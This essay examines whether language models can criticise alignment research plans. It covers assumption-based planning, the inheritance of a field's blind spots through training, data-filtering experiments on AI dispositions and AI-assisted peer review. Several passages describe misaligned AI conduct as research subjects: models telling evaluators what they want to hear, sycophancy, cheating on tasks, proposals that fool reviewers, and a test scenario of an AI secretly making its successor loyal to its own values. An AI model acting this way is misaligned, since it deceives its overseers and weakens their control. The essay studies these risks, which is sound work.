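# Language models as critics of research assumptions, and the blind spots they inherit

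## What a critic of research assumptions is asked to find

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. A research plan in the field usually describes a way a system could go wrong, proposes a training method or test to deal with it, and gives some reason to expect that results on today's models will carry over to later ones. The plan depends heavily on that reason because the systems most important to the plan often do not exist yet, so the researcher has to argue from premises instead of trying the method on them.

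Some of those premises may be false, and the person who wrote the plan is badly placed to notice which. One remedy is to use a language model, a program trained on a very large collection of text to produce new text, as a critic. The researcher gives it the plan and asks it to identify the plan's flaws or assumptions. The model costs little to run, and its work doesn't get worse from fatigue. But it learned about alignment largely from what alignment researchers have written, so its criticism may rest on the same assumptions as theirs.

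### Assumption-based planning

Military planners already have a method for finding premises. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) at RAND, an American policy research institute, set out a procedure they had developed while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. They define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. They deliberately left truth out of the definition because people disagree about which assertions are facts. For example, the claim that the Russian army will be the main military threat to the United States goes on the list of assumptions, even though some planners would call it a judgment and others would argue vehemently that it is a fact.

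By their definition, an assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls such assumptions load-bearing. The Army's concept for future warfare assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. Surprisingly, this assumption is not load-bearing, because the Army's operations would stay much the same if it fought a war alone. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. That assumption is load-bearing, because the concept would be in serious trouble if it were false.

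The procedure has five steps. Planners list the assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event within the plan's time horizon would make them false. For each of these they set signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show the assumption weakening. In the last two steps they plan shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar illustrates the steps with dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, phoning ahead for a good table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

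Unwritten assumptions take more work to find. Dewar and colleagues advise starting from the choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true of the world for each choice to be the right one. This works for "We will stress offensive operations", because an army could have chosen otherwise, but not for a promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality, because no army would choose the opposite. To show that a plan rests on an unwritten assumption, the analyst collects the places where the plan relies on it, works out how the plan would suffer without it, and points out that the plan never discusses that case.

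The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's concept, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is a single plan, sorted by the method's inventors, and the wider evidence is similar. Dewar says that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. He describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue, which surprised its own head of planning. He also concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises the method has prevented. Planners also can never know that their list is complete.

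The method needs one change to fit research. RAND's assumptions are about future events, but many premises of a research plan are about how things already are, such as how a model represents facts. A premise of this kind should count as "vulnerable" if it could well be false on present evidence, and its signpost will usually be an experimental result.

### Three layers of premises

Dewar and colleagues divide implicit assumptions into those the planners have not recognised and those they have suppressed, such as the assumption in an Army document that there will still be a separate Army in 15 years. For a research plan, sorting premises by who could have written them down is more useful.

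Stated premises are in the text. Admitted premises are not, but the author would grant them at once if asked. Shared assumptions are premises that nearly everyone in the field accepts, usually without stating them. An author trying to list every premise of the plan would miss them, and so would a colleague checking the list. A field's frame consists of its shared assumptions, its vocabulary, and its sense of which questions are worth asking.

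In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed to train AI systems with human feedback, then to train systems that help people evaluate AI, and finally to train systems that do alignment research. They stated a load-bearing assumption, that the transition from current systems to much more capable ones would be "somewhat continuous", and wrote that if it was not, most lessons from current models might not be directly useful. They also wrote, as a plain fact, that language models "out of the box" are not independent agents and so do not pursue goals of their own. Dewar and colleagues urge planners to look hardest for judgments that have "ossified into 'facts'", and this may be one. Developers now routinely train language models to act as agents, so anyone who reuses the argument has to check how much of it depended on the models not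 having that training.

Two twentieth-century accounts of science explain why shared assumptions stay off the list. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists learn mainly by working through model problems and their solutions. They learn to see a new problem as resembling an old one without being able to state, or even agree on, the rules behind the resemblance. Ordinary research, which Kuhn called normal science, moves quickly partly because nobody questions the foundations. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave a more psychological account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A person hammering a nail attends to the nail and feels the hammer only as pressure in the palm. Polanyi thought scientists rely on their basic premises in much the same way, using them to examine a problem without normally examining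 the premises themselves.

A checklist works well for premises that researchers already admit and will state when prompted. It can't uncover an assumption that nobody in the field regards as open to question, because each item is a question that somebody in the field thought to ask, and insiders answer it in the field's own terms.

An outside reviewer is valuable because they do not hold the field's frame. Dewar recommends that planners show their finished list to a fresh observer and say that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. The observer often adds something that seems too obvious to mention, and according to Dewar this is how some of the most critical implicit assumptions are found. He also warns that assumptions which everyone in an organisation accepts can become "unchallengeable". Similarly, Kuhn observed that the people who introduced a new framework in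 science had usually been very young or new to the field. But outsiders know less, so many of their objections will be false alarms, meaning mistaken or irrelevant, and somebody has to check them.

### An example plan

In one simple plan for making AI systems truthful, researchers train a model to be honest on questions whose answers people can check, then rely on its answers to questions that people cannot check. The plan is attractive because people most need help with the second group of questions.

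Its author would probably state that the checkable questions must be varied enough, since a model trained only on questions from arithmetic and geography might learn habits that hold only in those subjects. An easy way to check for this is to leave an entire subject out of training and see whether the model answers truthfully on it.

One explicit assumption is that the labels are correct. Training depends on people marking answers as true or false, and people make mistakes. If the markers share a misconception, training rewards the model for repeating it. Worse, the model may learn to give whatever answer the markers would approve of, which looks the same as honesty on every question they judge correctly but differs from it on questions they cannot judge. OpenAI wrote that its own methods might teach models to tell evaluators what they want to hear. The signpost that this assumption is failing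 would be a high error rate when more careful experts mark a sample again.

The shared assumption in the phrase "train a model to be honest" is that honesty is a stable property that a model carries from one question to the next. Whether a model answers truthfully might instead depend on the situation, including the subject, the wording of the question, and whether somebody seems likely to check the answer. In that case, training has produced truthful answers in situations like those in training, and an uncheckable question is by construction a different situation. Better labels would not fix this, and more varied training data would help only partly, because the training set cannot include uncheckable questions.

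Assigning a premise to a layer is a judgment about a particular field at a particular time. A researcher who studies how models behave across contexts might list the premise about honesty first. An assumption is also no longer shared once somebody writes it down and colleagues begin to argue about it. Dewar describes the reverse, in which explicit assumptions become part of an organisation's procedures and culture after a plan succeeds, until nobody remembers making them.

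### Pretraining and post-training

A language model gets its knowledge and manner in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict text. Software shows the model passages from the corpus, the collection of text chosen for training, and the model estimates which word or fragment comes next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which continues a passage in whatever way its corpus makes likely.

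Post-training turns that text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that raters approve of. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way from its base model GPT-3, using about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computation that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. People preferred the result to a base model a hundred times larger. Developers have since added other sources of reward, such as automatic tests that a program has to pass.

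Both stages affect how the model criticizes research. The corpus contains the objections that people in a field have already made to one another, and the raters' approval shapes which objections the model raises and how firmly it states them.

### The proposal to let AI evaluate alignment work

Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for using AI to help judge alignment research. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he argued that people could build a system good enough to speed up alignment research and spend their own effort evaluating its output, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. The plan he published with Schulman and Wu that August is based on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance.

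Leike (2022) made the full argument in December, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He pointed to mathematical problems whose solutions are far easier to check than to find, to sports, where spectators can tell who is winning, and to consumer goods, which buyers compare without being able to build them. His example from research was NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

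Leike finds that rate very high, but it looks less so compared with chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions by independent lottery would agree on 62.5% of them on average. Agreement is also a poor measure of how well reviewers find false assumptions, because two reviewers who hold the same false premise will agree about a paper that rests on it.

Leike did not claim that his examples settle the matter for alignment. He listed exceptions, including work built to deceive the evaluator and code too risky for the evaluator to run, and acknowledged that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether a given piece of conceptual work is progress. OpenAI did have one direct result for AI-assisted criticism, from a summarisation task in which people who saw a model's critical comments found 50% more flaws on average. This is encouraging for flaws that a person can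 confirm in the source text, but a premise missing from a research plan has no source text to compare it with.

In the comments under Leike's first post, one reader had already objected that searching for alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Another reader answered that the gap in difficulty between recognising good work and producing it varies by field, and is huge in mathematics and physics but probably middling in alignment. The first reader replied that good work is easy to recognise in mathematics and physics because they have robust definitions of what they study, which alignment lacks.

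A third contribution illustrated the worry with invented numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. A process that picks at random among the promising ones succeeds with probability 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Selecting harder for a promising appearance does not improve these odds, but more careful reviewing does, because it shrinks the set of wrong proposals that still look right. One critic replied that this kind of counting would equally imply that human researchers will almost certainly fail, which seems a fair objection to the numbers. The example still helps show what an automated critic could contribute. The critic removes wrong proposals whose faults it can detect, but if it shares the field's assumptions, it will miss those that fail because of one of these assumptions.

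John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, sees the difficulty in the person using the AI rather than in the AI itself. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares that person to a client who hires an expert without understanding the job. The client cannot tell a real expert from a confident impostor, and may not find out that the work has failed, in which case they won't know what to correct on the next attempt. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says he believes most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he never noticed, because he did not know what to pay attention to. A shared assumption is hard to notice for the same reason.

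Leike answered the general form of this argument, and a later reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 post gave a similar answer. If people could not recognise good alignment work, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone either. This counts against the claim that evaluation is hopeless, but it gives little assurance that any particular premise is true, since researchers in a field do recognise good ideas while holding on to a false assumption for decades.

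Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes the dispute more tractable by separating experimental research from conceptual research. Much alignment research is experimental and looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where the main way to evaluate a result is for people to think about it. Finding a plan's assumptions is mostly conceptual work, even when the plan itself is experimental. Kuhn's sense of "normal science" also suggests some caution about experimental research, because a good record of judging work within a framework doesn't show that people can judge the framework itself.

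### Competence and independence

This dispute conflates two questions about the critic. The first is whether it is competent, meaning that it can follow a technical argument and find real faults without raising so many false alarms that those faults are hard to pick out. The second is whether it is independent, meaning that it overlooks different things from the author and the author's colleagues. OpenAI touched on independence when it listed, among the limits of its approach, the possibility that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. Adding more critics does not necessarily help, since they may make some of the same errors.

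A critic can have competence or independence without the other. An intelligent visitor from another discipline may be independent but not competent enough to be useful, while a senior researcher from the next office is competent but shares the author's frame. For stated and admitted premises, a critic mostly needs competence. Given the example plan, a critic that knows ordinary machine learning practice should ask who marked the answers and how often they were wrong, and these questions are just as useful if alignment researchers would ask them too. The critic must also depart from the way the field talks if it is to ask whether honesty is the kind of thing a model can have, and skill at the field's usual objections is no evidence that it will.

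## How a field's assumptions can pass into a model trained on its writing

A language model can lose its independence as a critic during training, before anyone shows it a research plan. Researchers have tested parts of the process by which an assumption could pass from a field's writing into the model's criticism. Nobody seems to have traced a single assumption through the whole process, so the full mechanism is still an inference from how training works.

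### Continuing a text as its authors would

Pretraining has a simple mathematical objective. For a passage of N words, the software tries to minimise

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | all earlier words)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word. Across the corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often authors continue a passage in each possible way. Truth does not appear in the formula. A true sentence becomes more probable if authors write it often, and so does a false one.

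Suppose, with invented numbers, that when authors discuss the main weakness of plans like the example one for making a model honest, 60% write about wrong labels, 39.9% write about narrow training data and similar worries, and 0.1% ask whether honesty is a stable property at all. A perfect predictor would reproduce those proportions. If a researcher asks it for one objection, ten separate times, the chance of getting the question about honesty at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Over a thousand attempts, the chance is about 63%. The model can still produce the rare objection, but someone who asks once or twice will almost certainly get only the common ones.

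The plan's wording affects which part of the corpus the model's criticism draws on. An alignment researcher would write "Train a model to be honest and rely on generalisation", and in the corpus such sentences are often followed by a reply from another alignment researcher. That researcher would raise the familiar objections about labels and variety, which are sound, but the author could have heard them from a colleague. Suppose the author instead describes a firm that audits some of its employees' expense claims and trusts the rest because the audited ones were honest. The logic is much the same, but this passage resembles writing in management and psychology. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about whether honesty is a stable trait or depends on the situation, so the assumption that alignment researchers share is a familiar topic there.

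### Premises that nobody disputes in print

Writers tend to leave out what everybody knows, a habit called reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* by asking models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had found that small models exaggerated the bias in their training text, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones could overcome some of it. A large model can therefore learn some things that its training text rarely states, so a good critic may be able to report that alignment researchers take honesty to be a stable property, even if they rarely say so.

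Doubting the premise is harder, because to argue well about it a model needs to have seen which evidence people bring against it and which defences fail. When a field shares an assumption, its writing contains few such arguments. Something similar seems to happen with negative claims in science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses for research puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They counted null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Scientists rarely proposed these, and every model proposed them even less often, including systems that could search the web.

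Bao and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that scientists seldom publish null results, so models see few of them. They did not test this by changing the training text. If they are right, this matters for the example plan because the doubt about honesty is close to a null hypothesis, namely that truthfulness on checkable questions is not reliably related to truthfulness on uncheckable ones.

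Failed projects go missing in the same way. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific publishing selects for positive results and for ideas that fit prevailing theory, and that a model learns from whatever passes this filter. Searching the literature does not help the model, since unpublished results are not there to find. The paper cites a machine learning model that learned from chemists' unpublished failed syntheses and then chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. In alignment, a team that trained a model for honesty and saw the effect vanish on a new kind of question might have moved on to another project without publishing the result.

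Rogers and Teehankee (2025), in *Misaligned from Within*, make a broader argument based on research on organisations. People often say they welcome criticism of their basic assumptions but act in ways that prevent it, and Rogers and Teehankee argue that models learn this defensive pattern from human text. If so, training on more text would not necessarily help, because that text would contain the pattern too. Their argument relies on an analogy with human groups, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on models would be.

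### What raters reward

Post-training changes which of its possible answers a model tends to give. For the example plan, a rater might compare two criticisms, one that the author should measure how often the labels are wrong and another that honesty may not carry over from one situation to another. The rater can see at once what the author should do about the first, while the second takes more thought and could seem to dodge the plan's question. If raters usually choose the first, training makes that kind of answer more probable, even though nobody has decided that the second is wrong. Raters may also prefer answers in which the model agrees with the author, which encourages sycophancy.

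Raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct responses, according to a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Collecting more ratings does not solve this, because a system that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn this one too. The 2026 paper also found that training a model to imitate example answers, another common form of post-training, can make its output less or more varied, depending on the model and the data. Narrowing is therefore a risk of some kinds of post-training but does not follow from all of them.

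Bisht and colleagues report that 12 leading models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses in two areas of science, which they attribute to preference training. The result is hard to interpret because similarity between models can also come from their answering the same prompt. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that models all give similar answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the shared prompt explained much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

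A critic has to judge objections as well as produce them, and training may affect the two differently. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models through each stage of post-training. Every version wrote short stories and judged which was better in pairs of stories by the other family. Post-training made the stories less surprising per word fragment, as measured by an outside model, by 7 to 9% in one family and 24 to 25% in the other. Yet on the study's best estimates, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, with an upper limit of about five points for the most different pairs.

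Stories written by small models are very different from research criticism. If the result still applied, post-training would narrow the range of objections a model produces more than it would distort the model's assessment of an unusual objection written by someone else.

### The Alignment Pretraining experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested how writing about AI affects a model trained on it. They compared models that had seen different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had trained on about 550 billion words and word fragments.

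For one model, Tice and colleagues removed such text with a list of terms. Some terms removed a document by themselves, including the names of AI companies and safety organisations, technical phrases such as "large language models", and fictional villains such as Skynet. Other terms removed a document only if it combined an intelligent machine or other non-human being with a negative word, such as "robot" and "kills". They tuned the list until it caught all 230 documents about misaligned or hostile beings in a sample they had labelled by hand, and accepted that it would catch harmless documents too. It removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text and 7.9% of the text for a shorter final stage. They replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed.

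Two more models were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. The documents describe AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions, each of which describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for those, so they show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in training. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned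 action at these rates:

| Text about AI in training | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI systems choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI systems choosing well | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 9% and 6% is the clearest result in the table. The first three rows need more care. Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders, so a model that ignored the question and always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model was also the one most swayed by the order of the options, so some of its difference from the filtered model may come from that habit rather than from a worse disposition. Extra runs that added the documents at the very end of pretraining give better evidence that bad examples do harm. In those runs, the misaligned choice rose to 74% on the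 article questions and 68% on the textbook questions, which picking by position can't explain.

Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about AI systems choosing well. Oddly, the model trained on text about AI systems choosing badly throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

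The experiment shows that discussion of AI in a corpus can shape a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to choose when it plays an AI assistant. Whether the same discussion limits the model's criticism remains untested, because nobody gave these models a research plan or asked them to find a premise. The filter removed alignment research together with film plots and news reports, so the effect of the research literature alone is unknown. A model that had never read that literature might question the honesty premise more freely, or might not understand the plan well enough to say anything useful.

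The effect on dispositions may also be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a follow-up on a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million words and word fragments of Tice and colleagues' good examples, one on a similar amount of the bad ones, and one on neither. All three were then post-trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored alike, and in tests where the models acted as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly. The models researchers now use as critics have had this sort of reasoning training, so the rates in the table probably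 overstate pretraining's effect on them.

### Surprise and scientific impact

A critic that has learned the field's expectations might also treat an unlikely claim as mistaken. The harm this would do depends on how valuable unlikely claims turn out to be. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, studied more than two million papers using five open models. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss on a given text. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 13 equally likely words. They used only papers published after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised them.

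In the natural and social sciences, more surprising papers were more likely to appear in journals at either extreme of impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited. For each unit increase in the logarithm of perplexity, the odds that a paper appeared in the top 5% of journals rose by a factor of at least 1.72, and the odds that it appeared in the bottom 5% rose by a factor of at least 1.65. Award-winning conference papers and papers on lists of the year's breakthroughs were also more surprising than average. Within the top journals, though, surprising papers received fewer citations in the short term.

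Perplexity partly measures style, so Zhang and Evans replaced words with synonyms to see how much style mattered. This changed a paper's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, so they conclude that perplexity mostly reflects content. Their evidence of impact is weaker because journal prestige, awards and reviewers' ratings measure how a paper was received, and a well-received paper can still be wrong. Perplexity is also nearly useless for judging a single paper, since its correlation with conference reviewers' average ratings was as low as 0.03.

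A critic that rejected improbable claims would therefore discard many of the best ideas along with many of the worst, and favoring claims because they are improbable would work no better. Low probability is a reason to check a claim. This may not hold for every kind of work, because in the arts and humanities the pattern was reversed, and the least surprising papers appeared in the most prestigious journals. Conceptual alignment research resembles both groups in some ways, and it is unclear which pattern it follows.

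Recent evidence that models mark down what they find improbable is weaker than earlier evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested rated a response more highly when they found it easier to predict, whether or not they had written it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models at first seemed to favour their own selections, which should have been the most familiar to them, but this preference was no longer significant after controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini's models didn't consistently prefer predictable stories either. The bias seems to vary with the model and the task, and none of these tests used objections to research plans.

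### The case against inheritance

A model's training corpus is far larger than the field's own writing, though the argument so far has treated the two as the same. It includes work by people who think alignment research is misguided, by philosophers who doubt that a machine has beliefs it could be honest about, and by psychologists who have long argued over honesty. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, counts this breadth among the main advantages of AI in science. A model has learned the vocabulary of every discipline, and Jeannot considers it free of the confirmation biases that make whole communities overlook promising directions. Even Bisht and colleagues, who think that models are biased towards consensus, accept that models can connect two separate literatures. An objection that is new to alignment may be an old one in psychology, in which case a critic only has to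 apply it to alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, offers a second argument in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group claims that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude doesn't behave like a film robot, for example, and it seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, although most text comes from people who care less about it. The group also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more on difficult tasks. Even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. The group adds that any single piece of writing is a tiny fraction of the training data.

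That last point, about the size of the rest of the corpus, works well for a single essay. It is less reassuring for a shared assumption, because the assumption runs through most of what a field writes and a plan in the field's vocabulary prompts the model to draw on that writing in particular. The point about post-training is stronger. In OpenAI's follow-up, the effects of the documents mostly faded without any training aimed at them. This weakens the objection that training corrects a habit only where the habit lowers the model's reward, as cheating can, whereas assuming that honesty is a stable property doesn't lower reward on a mathematics problem. An assumption about how models work may last longer than a disposition to behave badly, since it is closer to knowledge, but no experiment described here compares the two.

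### Discoveries that came with a check

The strongest evidence that models can depart from what they have read comes from mathematics. Jeannot reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration to solve a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It built counterexamples with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. This result is especially relevant because the model concluded the opposite of what the literature had proposed. Models also proved major open conjectures later that year.

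The usual reply is that mathematics has a built-in way to check results. Bisht and colleagues restrict their argument to the natural sciences for this reason. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can accept an argument or locate its error within seconds. A computer simulation of a new material may take hours and gives only an approximate answer, and making the material can take months. A challenge to a field's frame is usually even harder to check, because people may disagree about what would count as an answer.

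An automatic check makes it practical to search for improbable ideas. In the invented example, a thousand attempts had a 63% chance of producing the rare objection about honesty. If a program could recognise the right objection, a researcher could run the thousand attempts and read only the one it picked out. Without such a program, somebody has to read a thousand objections, most of them commonplace, and that reader probably shares the assumptions that made the important one look odd. A model could do the sorting, but Bisht and colleagues point out that re-ranking a model's samples does not produce more of the ideas that post-training has made rare.

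The problems had also already been defined. Erdős had stated his conjecture precisely, and everybody agreed on what a point and a distance were. The model overturned an expectation within an accepted framework, which is different from noticing a question nobody has asked, or noticing that a term such as "honest" may not refer to one thing. Jeannot considers it unproven that AI can notice such things, and suggests testing this by having a model with only the science available in 1905 try to discover special relativity.

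But the reply proves less than people sometimes want it to, because a proof assistant can reject a bad proof but can't supply the idea for a good one. The model had to combine fields in a way no mathematician had tried, so training on human text evidently does not confine a model to what humans have already said about a problem. Inheritance is better understood as a strong bias towards the field's usual answers than as a limit on what the model can produce.

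Some challenges to a field's basic assumptions can also be checked. Bisht and colleagues cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the theory of periodic crystals ruled out. They suppose that a statistical model would have discarded the observation as an error, which is plausible but untested. Shechtman had a physical measurement to support his claim, and his colleagues were still hostile for several years, so a check does not guarantee quick acceptance among humans either.

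Researchers could also test the doubt about honesty. They could train a model to answer truthfully on one set of questions, then give it others whose answers they know but which, on all the evidence available to the model, nobody can check. If the model's truthfulness collapsed, that would be strong evidence against the premise. If it stayed truthful, the result would be harder to interpret, because somebody could still check every answer in the experiment.

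## What automated reviewers catch and miss in research papers

Most measurements of language models as critics come from scientific peer review. A finished paper is easier to criticize than a research plan because it already includes the results, but judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions takes some of the same skill as identifying what a plan assumes. Researchers can also compare the model's review with human reviews of the same paper, or check whether the model finds a flaw planted in it.

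### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer.

The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable available model at the time. Software first converted each PDF into text with marked-up equations, because the model had misread equations and tables in early trials. The model then examined the paper five times under separate instructions, covering its story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code while checking the evaluations and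 the mathematics, and search the web while judging significance. It combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as revealing an author's identity, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The whole run took less than 24 hours and cost under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the credits to pay for it.

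One instruction matters for finding assumptions because it led the model to compare each paper with what the field had already accepted. When judging significance, the model had to rely on work published at leading venues and disregard preprints and anything else that had not passed peer review. This rule reasonably protects against unreliable sources, but in alignment, where many arguments first appear in blog posts, it would hide much of the disagreement from the critic.

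Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of the nine qualities. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and to the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). AI reviews scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

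Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, while 21.3% disagreed. However, 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. These responses are the pilot's best evidence that the model overlooks different things from people, although respondents were comparing it with an imagined human reviewer.

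Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it did not. One possible reason is that few of the new concerns were about anything the paper's conclusions depended on. Reviewers may also have found the same serious problems themselves or already made up their minds.

As in most surveys, people chose whether to answer, which may have skewed the results. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, but this is hard to interpret because a review without a score may be easier to like than one that recommends rejection.

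In 320 written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were that the reviews dwelt on minor issues, ran too long, misread facts and showed a shallow understanding of the research area. One author, who praised the technical scrutiny, wrote that the AI sometimes lacked a long-standing expert's insight into the unstated implications of a study's limitations, or into the novelty of work slightly outside the mainstream. We would expect these mistakes from a critic that had absorbed the field's assumptions, but they could also come from one that was merely less competent than an expert.

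### What people and models criticise

Several studies compare human and model criticisms of the same papers, mostly using ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Mind the Blind Spots*) tested eight models on 676 rejected ICLR papers. The researchers labelled every strength and weakness by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by its aspect, such as validity or novelty. They checked whether the labels on a model's points matched the labels on the points that had mattered most in the human reviews.

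The study measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that the experts also had with the share of the experts' labels that the model found. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.37. Agreement on the actual criticisms was presumably lower, because two different complaints about the same experiment could carry the same label.

The models focused on whether methods and experiments were technically valid. They often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised a paper for lacking it. DeepSeek-R1's labels agreed well with the experts' on weaknesses in experiments, at 0.85. Agreement was only 0.20 on weaknesses in the problem itself, which include a paper's motivation and how it defines its task. A doubt about whether honesty is the right thing to train for would probably count as a weakness in the problem.

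All eight models are now outdated. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had the more recent GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, divided equally among rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers chosen for talks. The models complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with existing methods, and less often about how much computation a method needs. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones but, unlike the human reviewers, none rated talks significantly above posters. The comparison of talks and posters somewhat favours the human reviewers, because the conference used their ratings in its decisions.

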